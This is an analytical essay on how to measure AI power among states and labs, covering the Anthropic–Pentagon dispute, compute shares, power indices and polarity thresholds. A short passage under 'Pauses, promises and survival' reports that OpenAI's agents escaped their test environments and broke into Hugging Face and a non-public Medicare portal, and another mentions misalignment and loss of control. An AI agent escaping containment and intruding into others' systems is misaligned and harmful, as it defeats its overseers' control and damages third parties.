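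Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. On 27 August the district court in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, and it struck down the measures. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a different law, as reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not bar Claude from the federal government as a whole, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the administration opposed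 the request in November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

Anthropic met the criterion of refusal better than the standard case against labs would predict. It turned down a demand from the world's strongest military and kept its staff, its models and both restrictions, and Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. By the company's own estimate, this cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But Anthropic defended itself by asking the courts to restrain another branch of the American state, and a unit under anarchy has no such court to turn to. Its protection also depended on how far judges were willing to go, and in April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges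 weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. The district court found that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, nor see how the Pentagon used it. The limits on use existed only in the contract. The appeals court's majority was concerned with how models are designed. Anthropic builds some restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design a model to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract. The two findings are compatible because a deployed model stays as it is, but a customer who wants a better one has to go back to the lab that trains it. A lab's leverage therefore lies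 mostly in its next model, and it shrinks when other labs offer something comparable. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government's position for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Seventeen former national security officials took the opposite view in a court filing, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They warned that excluding Anthropic could deprive the government of access to advanced AI, and pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. News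 reports in April, while the dispute was in court, indicated that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos.

Both arguments are relevant to what kind of power a state has over a lab. The government showed that it could exclude Anthropic from military work at short notice, but not that it could make an unwilling lab work for it. Exclusion hurts the company but also leaves the state with fewer capabilities.

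### Pauses, promises and survival

Labs also make decisions that look like those of governments. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that failed training runs, pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from their test environments. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and entered a non-public portal for Australian Medicare statistics.

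Parrack calls the pauses forced, but OpenAI imposed them itself in response to accidents. They show how much discretion the law leaves to a lab, not that a lab acts as states do under anarchy. A state that stops arming while its rivals continue may be risking its survival, whereas OpenAI was risking revenue and market position, with American police and armed forces still protecting its buildings. The break-ins are perhaps the closest any lab came in 2026 to using force against outsiders, but they hardly meet that criterion, because a company whose agents break out does not command them as a government commands an army.

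The heads of several labs have since called for slower development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes American rules on how companies allocate their compute. Competing companies can ask for such rules because the government above them could enforce the rules. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, so it resembles a treaty that nobody can enforce. But Congress could turn the companies' promises into law, while no legislature has authority over both the United States and China.

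Anthropic's published strategy also depends on the American government. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In the better one, American policymakers have tightened export controls, disrupted Chinese distillation of American models and sped up the adoption of AI in democracies. In the worse one, they have not acted, and Chinese companies catch up. Small states also ask stronger ones for help and still count as units, but an actor that depends on the American government to secure its position is hardly a rival of that government.

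### Chinese labs

American and Chinese labs differ in how far the state directs them and whether they can resist it in public. Private ownership does not distinguish them, since DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese labs, grew out of a private investment fund. In testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan described Chinese national programmes that steer AI into manufacturing, health care, research and public services. Segal also points to a decade of military-civil fusion, a policy that speeds the transfer of civilian technology to the Chinese army.

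The Chinese state has also overruled technology companies abruptly. In November 2020, regulators stopped the initial public offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. The offering would have been the largest in history. Ant did not challenge the decision in court.

No Chinese lab is known to have publicly defied the army as Anthropic defied the Pentagon. This is weak evidence that Chinese labs are obedient, because a lab that resisted would have good reason to do so quietly. It is better evidence that they lack the legal protection that made Anthropic's refusal possible. Labs in neither country meet Waltz's condition, but an analyst can more readily assume that a lab's resources are at the government's disposal in China than in the United States. Still, Chan thinks that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for the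 economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across the board), and he does not describe a government trying to take over frontier AI development.

### How the choice of unit changes the measurement

In Parrack's essay, the size of the American lead over China depends on whether states or labs are compared. He puts the American advantage in AI compute at about 9 to 1, but a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this would make the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast if the two labs' models were equally capable. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in compute because more chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

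If research speed grows as compute raised to a power *a*, his last two figures give 3.5ᵃ = 1.9, so *a* is about 0.5 and speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. The American lead in research speed, 1.9 times when labs work separately, would then be about 3 times if each country combined all its compute in one project, because 3 is the square root of the ninefold American lead in total compute.

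The ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from 9 for the countries to 3.5 for the labs because the leading American lab has a smaller share of its country's compute than the Chinese lab has of China's. American compute is spread across more owners and uses. Suppose, for illustration, that the Chinese lab has a quarter of China's compute. If China's total is 1, the Chinese lab has 0.25, the American lab has 3.5 × 0.25 = 0.875, and the United States has 9, so the American lab has just under 10 percent of its country's total.

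Of the two compute ratios, the national one is the better guide to deployment, meaning the use of finished models. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares AI systems to remote employees and argues that an economy with ten times the compute can employ proportionally more of them. A bank and a hospital can use models from competing companies, and their work adds up without coordination. Frontier research adds up less well because competing labs keep their results secret and repeat one another's experiments. American companies also spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out.

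### The pooling problem

Parrack raises an objection to his own argument: China might pool its compute while the United States could not. In the example, a Chinese national project would have 1 unit of compute and the leading American lab 0.875. An American advantage of 3.5 to 1 would become a small disadvantage, even though neither country's supply of chips had changed. This would happen whenever the leading Chinese lab had less than 1/3.5, or about 29 percent, of China's compute before pooling. If it had half, the American lab would have 1.75 units and would stay ahead even if China pooled all its compute.

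To pool its compute, the Chinese government would have to take chips away from the banks, factories and ministries using them, and make rival teams with different hardware and software work together. The United States would need to pool far less, because one ninth of its compute would equal all of China's. The objection succeeds only if no American lab has that much compute and the government cannot bring several labs together.

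Parrack also calculates that if China put half its compute into research, the United States could match this effort and still have roughly 17 times as much compute as China left for deployment. In units of China's total compute, that is (9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 17. This calculation subtracts only one matching effort. If three American labs each made one, the ratio would be (9 − 1.5) / 0.5 = 15, still a very large lead. Parrack further claims that each lab could match the Chinese effort with a small fraction of its own compute, but this depends more heavily on how concentrated Chinese compute is. In the example, 0.5 is more than half of the leading American lab's compute. If one Chinese lab held all of China's compute, its American counterpart would have 3.5 and would need only a seventh of it to match the Chinese effort.

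An analyst may therefore credit a state with its labs' combined compute if the labs' work adds up without coordination, as in commercial deployment, or if the government can direct the labs to a common purpose. Directing them takes legal authority, enough time to enforce it and engineers who cooperate. The dispute with Anthropic shows that even deployment can require such direction, because the Pentagon could not count on a model for uses that its developer had ruled out.

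### Three rules for counting

Fareed Zakaria drew a similar distinction in *From Wealth to Power* (1998) between national power, which is everything a country has, and state power, which is the part its government can extract for its own purposes. He used it to explain why the United States expanded abroad so slowly after the Civil War, when the country was rich but its federal government was weak.

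A state's usable AI compute can be written as *M* = *m*₁*c*₁ + *m*₂*c*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*c*ₙ, where *c*ⱼ is the compute of owner *j* and *m*ⱼ, between 0 and 1, is the share of it that the government could direct to a given purpose within a given time. If the United States could direct 30 percent of its compute to a military project within a year, and China 90 percent, a 9-to-1 American advantage in total compute would be a 3-to-1 advantage in usable compute. These percentages are invented, and they would differ by purpose. For example, Anthropic refused to supply autonomous weapons but provided Mythos to government partners for defensive cybersecurity.

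| Rule | What it compares | American advantage in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| States only | All compute in each country | 9 to 1 | It treats every lab's compute as available to the government |
| Labs only | The leading lab in each country | 3.5 to 1 | It ignores what a government could add or take away |
| States with what they can mobilise | The compute each government could direct to one purpose | 3 to 1, if the shares are 30 and 90 percent | The shares are hard to observe before a crisis |

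Counting only states keeps Waltz's units and is adequate for comparing whole economies. Counting only labs suits the study of competition between companies, such as which of them is likely to release the next leading model. Treating labs as units of international structure would put OpenAI and China on one list, although only China has an army and can make laws.

Crediting states with what they can mobilise is the best of the three rules for measuring strategic power. It keeps states as the units without assuming that they own everything within their borders. If a lab can withhold part of its compute, the analyst subtracts that part from the state's total but does not count the lab as a pole. Estimating the share the United States can mobilise requires judgement, because the evidence comes largely from one dispute that was still before the courts in November 2026, and a war could raise the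 share quickly.

The rule also brings domestic institutions back into the measurement, because American courts and Chinese party control affect how much of its labs' capability each government can use. Waltz excluded forms of government from structure, but he listed political stability and competence among a state's capabilities, along with population, territory, resources, economic strength and military strength. A government's ability to mobilise its labs can enter his theory in the same way, as long as the analyst counts only its effect on usable capability and not whether the government is a democracy.

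## Which AI assets count as capabilities

To credit a state with the assets it can mobilise, we first need to decide which assets matter. Compute is the easiest to count, but Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, names a dozen fields in which a country could lead in AI, from benchmark scores and cyber defence to robotics and technical education. He points out that different countries could lead in different fields. If every field counted, many countries could claim to be ahead in something.

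### Capabilities, resources and outcomes

A capability, such as a finished warhead, is a means that a state can use within a stated time to protect itself or produce wealth. A latent resource, such as uranium ore, is something the state would have to develop first. The stated time matters because untrained recruits would be little help in a war next week but could fight in one next year.

Capabilities do not guarantee that a state gets its way. In 1957, the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power by outcomes, saying that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Waltz rejected such definitions for his theory because if we call whoever wins a dispute the more powerful side, power cannot explain who wins. The United States lost the Vietnam War despite having far greater capabilities than North Vietnam, which is puzzling only if capabilities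 and outcomes are different things.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* makes a similar distinction for weapons that do not yet exist, such as an AI that could disarm an adversary by cyberattack or find its nuclear weapons. Such a weapon would give its owner a significant advantage, but powerful states would still struggle, perhaps more than before, to turn military capabilities into the political results they want.

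### A new item or a multiplier of the old ones

Waltz's list of capabilities includes population and territory, resources, economic strength, military strength, and political stability and competence, but not technology as a separate item. Electricity, for example, raised a state's rank only through the factories and armies that used it.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) treats AI as an instrument of national power with its own measures. It bases them on measures of combat aircraft, since a small fleet of fifth-generation jets can match a larger second-generation fleet. It proposes measuring a state's computing capacity in zettaFLOPS (10²¹ operations a second) and counting its frontier models in the latest generation, the last three generations and all generations. It also proposes recording the domestic share of each, because a foreign supplier can cut off the rest.

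*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine. Horowitz sees AI as an enabler that improves many other things rather than as a weapon. Bauschard's reply to Amodei supports this comparison. Amodei had warned that China could dominate democracies militarily if it led in AI, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard answers that a country whose models score higher on benchmarks must still source the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to the front before it can use such drones.

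An economic model shows how AI could multiply the items on Waltz's list. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models a country's output per person as *y* = *k*ᵅ[*X*(1 + *ηa*)]¹⁻ᵅ, where *k* is capital per person, *X* the quality of technology, *a* the number of AI agents per human worker and *η* the productivity of an agent compared with a human. The report sets α, the share of income that goes to capital, at 0.3. If a country has one agent for each worker and agents are as productive as humans, its effective labour doubles. With the same capital, output is multiplied by 2⁰·⁷, a rise of about 62 percent. The same percentage gain adds much more output to a large economy than to a small one.

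But the number of AI agents a country can run depends on its chips, not on the size of its population. A country with 10 million workers and 90 million equally productive agents would have as much effective labour as one with 100 million workers and no agents. Horowitz notes that Australia, Canada and Israel, which have more capital than labour, find it attractive to substitute capital for labour in their armed forces. AI could therefore make population less important relative to the other items on Waltz's list. The size of this effect depends on how many jobs AI can do, and Sytsma's formula assumes that it can do all of them.

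AI is better described as a multiplier than as a separate capability, because listing it separately would double-count some gains that already appear in output and military strength. A separate tally of AI assets is still useful for future gains, since a data centre finished this year may not affect output until later years.

### Four criteria

An AI asset should enter a description of structure only if it meets four criteria.

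To count as a capability, an asset must be something analysts can compare across states, because a distribution requires at least a ranking. Precise units are unnecessary, since Waltz listed political competence, which has no units. Even comparisons in dollars can mislead. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that private AI investment in the United States in 2024 was nearly twelve times China's $9.3 billion, but cautions that the comparison leaves out Chinese government money. It estimates that Beijing spent $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. If a tenth of that went to AI in equal yearly amounts, it would add $9 billion a year to China's total and cut the American lead to about six to one.

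An AI asset counts as a capability only if its holder can keep it from others. Published mathematics is essential to AI, but it cannot make one state stronger than another if both can read it. Exclusion does not have to be perfect, because many capabilities leak slowly.

A lead in the asset must last at least as long as it takes to convert that lead into strategic power. A fixed minimum, such as five years, would be arbitrary because conversion times vary. A two-week lead would be enough for a cyberweapon that could disarm a rival in an hour, but not for a tool that factories need ten years to adopt.

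Finally, the asset must convert into security or wealth. A program that can only play Go gives a state neither, even if it plays better than any human.

An asset that fails one of these criteria may still matter. For example, an asset that every state can obtain may be a condition they all face rather than an advantage for any one of them.

### Applying the criteria

| Asset | Comparable? | Can one holder keep it? | Does a lead last? | Does it convert? | Result |
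|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, by processing speed | Yes, though owners can rent out access | Years | Yes, with electricity and skilled staff | Capability |
| Electricity | Yes, in gigawatts | Largely | Often decades | For AI, only with chips | Latent resource for AI |
| Talent | Roughly | Partly, since people can move | Years | Yes, with chips | Capability of the country where people work |
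| Algorithms | Poorly | Only while they are secret | Usually not long | Yes | Mostly excluded |
| Data | Poorly | Only if private | It varies | Yes, if relevant to the task | Counts only if exclusive |
| Deployment | Roughly | Yes, in practice | Years or decades | Yes, directly | Capability |

Chips come closest to meeting all four criteria. Sytsma assumes in his simulations that a hardware lead, left to itself, would halve in roughly two to seven years. He bases this on how long it takes to build a chip factory (2.5 to 6.5 years) and a data centre (1.25 to 5.5 years).

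An abundant asset can remain latent when another asset it depends on is scarce, as with chips and electricity. If a country has a million AI chips that each need 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, it needs 1.5 gigawatts to run them all. If it can spare only 1 gigawatt, a third of the chips stand idle and buying more is pointless. A country with plenty of electricity and few chips has the opposite problem. According to *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, China builds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. This helps China in AI only to the extent that it can get chips to use the power, although its factories benefit either way.

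Talent is harder to compare because headcounts do not measure skill. Where researchers work after their training also matters, since one who leaves China for a job in California adds to American capability for as long as she stays.

A single algorithm is a poor candidate for a capability because anyone can use the idea once it is published. Google released its machine-learning software TensorFlow to the public in 2015, and Horowitz cites this as a reason to expect fast diffusion. A model's weights are easier to withhold than an idea because a rival needs the file itself. The ability to invent algorithms also lasts longer than any single algorithm. According to Segal, the ability to develop new models and much of the insight into their strengths and weaknesses are found mainly in the frontier labs.

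Public web pages do not give any state an advantage over others, but a navy's sonar recordings might. Data set size alone is not enough to rank countries, because a terabyte of sonar recordings has different uses from a terabyte of film.

Deployment means that companies, agencies and armed forces use AI in their work. Surveys measure it roughly, since one firm may count using a chatbot as adoption while another counts only a redesigned production line. Deployment meets the other criteria well. If a hospital has reorganised itself around AI, its competitors can buy the same model, but they still have to do the reorganising themselves.

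### How AI becomes wealth and security

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Jacob Stokes argues that neither the United States nor China would automatically gain geopolitical dominance by building AGI. To convert AGI into power, either state would have to apply it to particular valuable tasks, and AGI would have to do them better or more cheaply than the alternatives. This might prove unworkable in some cases.

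Stokes proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could affect the balance of power: faster economic growth and greater productive capacity, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. Growth and new military capabilities would add to two items on Waltz's list. Influence over what people around the world read and believe is not on the list and is closer to power over outcomes. The political effects would affect stability and competence and could weaken the state that has AGI, so Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society. Misalignment, where an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, could make AGI a danger to its owner and everyone else.

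Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts much larger effects from a lead. It says that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and that the leading countries' economies would far outgrow the rest within ten years.

Sytsma's model makes it possible to say when a lead would grow like this and when it would fade. He distinguishes a first-mover advantage, which is a temporary head start, from a decisive economic advantage, in which a lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. In the simplest case, *x* is the gap in the quality of their AI and *z* is the gap in how widely they have deployed it. Leaving out the initial head start, and with letters for the catch-up rates that differ from Sytsma's, the gaps change each year as follows:

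change in *x* = *βz* − *ux*

change in *z* = *ρx* − *vz*

Here *β* measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and *ρ* measures the extent to which better AI speeds up deployment. The rates *u* and *v* measure how quickly the follower catches up in quality and deployment. If both rates are positive, the gaps close when *uv* is greater than *βρ* and widen when it is smaller.

Suppose *u* and *v* are both 0.2 and the two gaps start equal. If *β* and *ρ* are 0.1, the gaps halve about every seven years. If *β* and *ρ* are 0.3, they double about every seven years. Sytsma measures gaps in logarithms, so a doubled gap turns a lead of 2 to 1 into one of 4 to 1. In this second case, which Sytsma calls a flywheel, the follower copies as fast as before, but the leader learns from deployment faster than the follower can copy.

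Hardware shortages slow deployment but do not necessarily help the follower. If the leader spends its extra income on chips, it can run more AI, learn more from running it and earn still more. A lead can also grow through an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up AI research. In the equations, *u* is then negative, and the gap in quality widens even if the leader learns nothing from deployment.

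Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering twenty years. About a fifth of them converged, and about half ended with the leader's income a hundred times the follower's. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 percent of the cases with this hundredfold gap. Reinvestment in hardware accounted for nearly all the others, and the flywheel alone accounted for only two cases.

The percentages reflect the input ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew each uncertain quantity evenly from a wide range, which for *u*, in the notation used here, runs from −0.5 to 0.3. Five-eighths of that range is negative, so the choice of range alone put an intelligence explosion in about 62 percent of the runs. More than half of the remaining runs converged. The runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap were mostly mild, with an average income ratio of about 1.3 after twenty years.

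A more robust result is that lengthening the head start from three months to two years barely changed how many runs converged but, where investment adjusted quickly, raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent. In the model, feedback determines whether a lead lasts, and the head start affects how large it becomes. The model assumes that AI stays under control and works reliably, so it leaves out the misalignment that Stokes includes.

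### Inventing AI or spreading it

Horowitz's adoption capacity theory explains why some armed forces benefit more than others from an innovation. An innovation's spread depends on what it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it used carriers mainly to launch spotter planes. The Japanese and American navies used them as mobile airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, although the methods were widely known. In 1940 Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, radios and aircraft, but Germany combined them in a new way of fighting.

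In 2018, Horowitz described two ways military AI might spread. If its important uses resemble civilian ones, as image recognition does, companies will spread the technology and the first mover's advantage will be brief. If they have no civilian counterpart, as may be true of software that directs an entire battle, rivals will find them harder to copy and the first mover will keep its lead longer. He was writing about narrow AI built for single tasks. Today's general models make it more plausible that companies will spread the technology, but they do not make it easier for an army to change its promotion rules or give up the weapons around which its officers built their careers.

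Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding thinks countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, more widely than their rivals do. An older theory holds that they rise by dominating innovation in a new leading industry. Diffusion takes decades and requires many competent engineers, not just a few brilliant ones. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in synthetic dyes, but the United States became the foremost economic power, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry. The United States also had a vast home market and abundant resources, so the case does not isolate diffusion as the cause.

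The Cipher Brief's article applies the same reasoning to the present. It claims that the economic advantage goes to whoever spreads AI across industries first, and that China is probably ahead in this. It cites China's 54 percent share of the world's industrial robot installations and the more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Robots are evidence of industrial strength, but many of them do not use advanced AI. Downloads show even less about the spread of AI within China, because people anywhere can download a model.

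Ding and Horowitz think that using a technology well matters more than inventing it, though Horowitz allows that inventors may keep an advantage in purely military AI. Stokes thinks AGI gives a state power only when the state applies it. *The Free World Must Prevail* emphasizes reaching superintelligence first. In Sytsma's model, either invention or use can produce a lasting lead, but most of the extreme leads involve invention that speeds up further invention.

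The disagreement therefore depends largely on the sign of *u*, which reflects whether a lead in AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up. Historical evidence on this is weak, because none of the technologies in Ding's cases could do the research needed to improve itself. If *u* is positive, diffusion deserves most of the weight. If it is negative by a wide margin, the country that invents first may pull so far ahead that the follower's skill at adoption hardly matters.

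### Turnover at the top

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, which can be used to test how long a lead in invention lasts. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023. Epoch AI puts the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

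These figures describe models, not labs, so a change in first place can be a lab overtaking its own earlier model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro, with a higher score. Some changes in first place may also be ties. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed GPT-5.2 Pro by less than one point in February 2026, although the uncertainty around each score spans about ten points. Even so, first place on the index fails the criterion of durability, because seven weeks is far too short for an army to reorganise or an industry to retrain its staff.

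The results differ when the units are states. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Later scores fit this pattern. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six months earlier. Google DeepMind complicates the comparison because its headquarters are in London. Epoch AI listed it under both the United States and the United Kingdom in earlier data, but only under the United States in later data.

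Other accounts put China closer. The Cipher Brief's article gives a gap of two to three months. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Index Shows GPT-5.4 Pro Leads*, a short news item, reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found American and Chinese models trading places at the top of performance rankings. Different rankings can have different leaders, so this does not necessarily contradict Epoch AI's result, but it makes that result less certain. On Epoch AI's measure, the lead was stable among states but not among labs. The ability to keep producing frontier models therefore meets the durability criterion, even though no single model does.

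The lag has not widened steadily, which it probably would have if the American lead were strongly reinforcing itself. This is only weak evidence about the future, because humans still did much of the research in those years.

The value of a seven-month lead depends on how fast AI raises output. If AI adds 3 percent a year and both countries deploy new models equally quickly, the leader's output is about 1.7 percent higher than it would be without the lead. If AI adds 30 percent a year, the same lead raises output by about 17 percent. In either case, a follower that takes seven months less to deploy a new model would cancel the advantage.

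## Measuring the distribution of AI capability

Even if we know that the United States is seven months ahead of China in models and has seven times as much AI compute, we still need a rule for turning such measurements into a count of poles. Political scientists have been looking for one since the 1960s, mostly using data on troop numbers and steel production, but their formulas work for any asset that can be counted and divided into shares.

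### Indices of national power

Quantitative researchers often measure state power with the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, the dataset behind it, covers the years 1816 to 2022 with six indicators: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. A state's score is the average of its six shares of the world total:

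CINCᵢ = (*s*ᵢ₁ + *s*ᵢ₂ + *s*ᵢ₃ + *s*ᵢ₄ + *s*ᵢ₅ + *s*ᵢ₆) / 6

Here *s*ᵢ₁ is state *i*'s share of the first indicator, and so on. A state with 10 percent of the world's energy consumption and 4 percent of each of the other five indicators scores (10 + 5 × 4) / 6 = 5 percent.

Because each indicator has a sixth of the weight, one bad number can distort the whole score. An early version of the data gave Russia 15.2 million soldiers in 2000 when the correct figure was about 1 million. According to Correlates of War, correcting this typo in one of 72,000 values lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

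The choice of indicators is a more serious problem. CINC counts people twice, in total and in cities, and ignores how productive they are. For 2012, China's score was about 0.22 and America's about 0.14, although few analysts at the time considered China the stronger power. AI would affect the index only indirectly, for example through the electricity that data centres use.

Suppose we replaced steel with AI compute. China made nearly half of the world's steel in 2012, and the United States made about 6 percent. Their recent shares of compute are roughly 10 percent and 75 percent. Using those shares instead would lower China's score to about 0.16 and raise America's to just over 0.25. This calculation mixes data from different years, so it doesn't describe any actual year, but it shows that replacing one of six indicators can change which state leads.

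Michael Beckley objected to CINC for a different reason in *The Power of Nations* (2018). He argued that such indices count a country's resources without subtracting what it spends on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. China had one of the world's largest economies in 1839 but lost the First Opium War to Britain. Beckley therefore multiplies a country's gross domestic product by its GDP per head, as a rough measure of what is left over:

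net power = GDP × (GDP / population) = GDP² / population

The United States, with a GDP of about $30 trillion and 340 million people, scores about ten times as high on Beckley's formula as China, with $19 trillion and 1.4 billion people. Adjusting for China's lower prices raises its GDP to about $41 trillion, which leaves the American score only about twice the Chinese one. The formula squares GDP, so it also magnifies any disagreement about how to measure GDP.

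The formula would also give AI a lot of weight. If AI agents doubled a country's output without adding to its population, the country's score would quadruple. Beckley's reasoning supports some of this increase, since AI agents need no food or pensions, but the formula does not subtract the cost of the chips and electricity they use.

Researchers at the University of Denver's Korbel School offer further alternatives, including the Global Power Index. They define power as a state's potential to achieve the outcomes it wants. This is closer to Dahl's definition than to Waltz's, although their indices still measure material capabilities.

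### From shares to concentration

James Lee Ray and J. David Singer proposed in 1973 to summarise a whole distribution in one number. Their index of concentration, CON, uses the share *s* of each of *N* states:

CON = √[(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ² − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*)]

If all the states have equal shares, the squares of the shares add up to 1/*N* and CON is 0. If one state has everything, the squares add up to 1 and CON is 1. For any other distribution, CON is the standard deviation of the shares divided by the largest standard deviation possible with *N* states.

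The inverse of the same sum, 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²), is the effective number of units. Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera introduced it to political science in 1979 to count parties. If four parties each hold a quarter of the seats, the effective number is 4. If one party holds 70 percent and the other three hold 10 percent each, it is 1.9, because the three small parties count for much less than the large one.

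Epoch AI is widely reported to have estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and China had about 10 percent. Many countries share the remaining 15 percent, and the analyst has to decide how to count them.

| How the analyst treats the other countries | *N* | Sum of squared shares | CON | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out (the US then has 88 percent, China 12) | 2 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
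| Counts them as one bloc | 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 1.7 |
| Divides the 15 percent among ten equal states | 12 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 1.7 |
| Counts one bloc and adds 190 states with no compute | 193 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.7 |

CON rises from 0.63 to 0.77 when the analyst adds 190 states that own no chips to the original three, even though no chips have changed hands. It rises because CON compares the actual distribution with perfect equality among *N* states, and an American share of 75 percent is further from an equal share of one in 193 than from one in three. Singer and his colleagues kept *N* small by using the index mainly for lists of major powers, but they had to decide which states were major powers before measuring how concentrated power was.

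A state with no compute adds nothing to the sum of squares, so including it does not change the effective number. Leaving out states that do have compute still changes the number, as the top row shows. The effective number is the better of the two measures for AI because most states have almost no advanced chips, and the analyst need not decide whether to include them.

More recent data change the results less than the choice of *N* does. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Treating the other 18 percent as one bloc gives a CON of 0.58 and an effective number of 1.8. Dividing it equally among ten states gives 0.70 and 1.9. Replacing the old estimate with the new one lowers CON by about 0.04, while splitting the bloc into ten states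 raises it by more than 0.1.

If one state has 75 percent of the total, the effective number of states must lie between 1.6 (a single rival has the other 25 percent) and 1.8 (the rest is spread thinly over very many states). An effective number in this range therefore tells us little about whether the leader has a serious rival, and it is a mistake to read 1.7 or 1.8 as a world with almost two poles. Epoch AI's figures for clusters in May 2025 give 75 percent to the United States, 15 to China and 10 to everybody else. The later figures, in which the shares of China and everybody else are swapped, yield the same effective number of 1.7. To find out whether there is a second pole, we have to look at the second state's share directly.

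### Thresholds for a pole

Waltz left counting poles to common sense, but other scholars have set numerical thresholds. William Thompson and colleagues, building on work by George Modelski, call a system unipolar if one state has at least half of the relevant capabilities and bipolar if two states have at least a quarter each. If neither condition holds and three or more states have at least 5 percent each, the system is multipolar. Randall Schweller, in *Deadly Imbalances* (1998), instead requires a pole to have at least half the capabilities of the strongest state.

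These rules can give different results for the same data. In the CINC scores for 2012, China had 0.22, the United States 0.14 and India about 0.08. Schweller's rule yields two poles, because the American score is more than half of China's and India's is not. Thompson's rule yields a multipolar system, because no state reaches 0.25 and three have more than 0.05.

The rules give the same result for AI compute. The United States has 72 or 75 percent of the total, which is more than half, and China has far less than half of the American share. No other country could have half of the American share either. The shares cannot add up to more than 100 percent, so a second state can have half as much as the leader only if the leader has no more than two-thirds of the total.

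The American share of newly supplied compute was below two-thirds from 2022 to 2024, at 60 to 63 percent, according to Epoch AI's annual figures as relayed by Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. It rose to 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. On these figures, the non-American share was large enough for a second pole until 2024, but China's part of it was too small to make China one. If the American share of new supply stays at 78 percent, the American share of the total stock will keep rising towards 78 percent.

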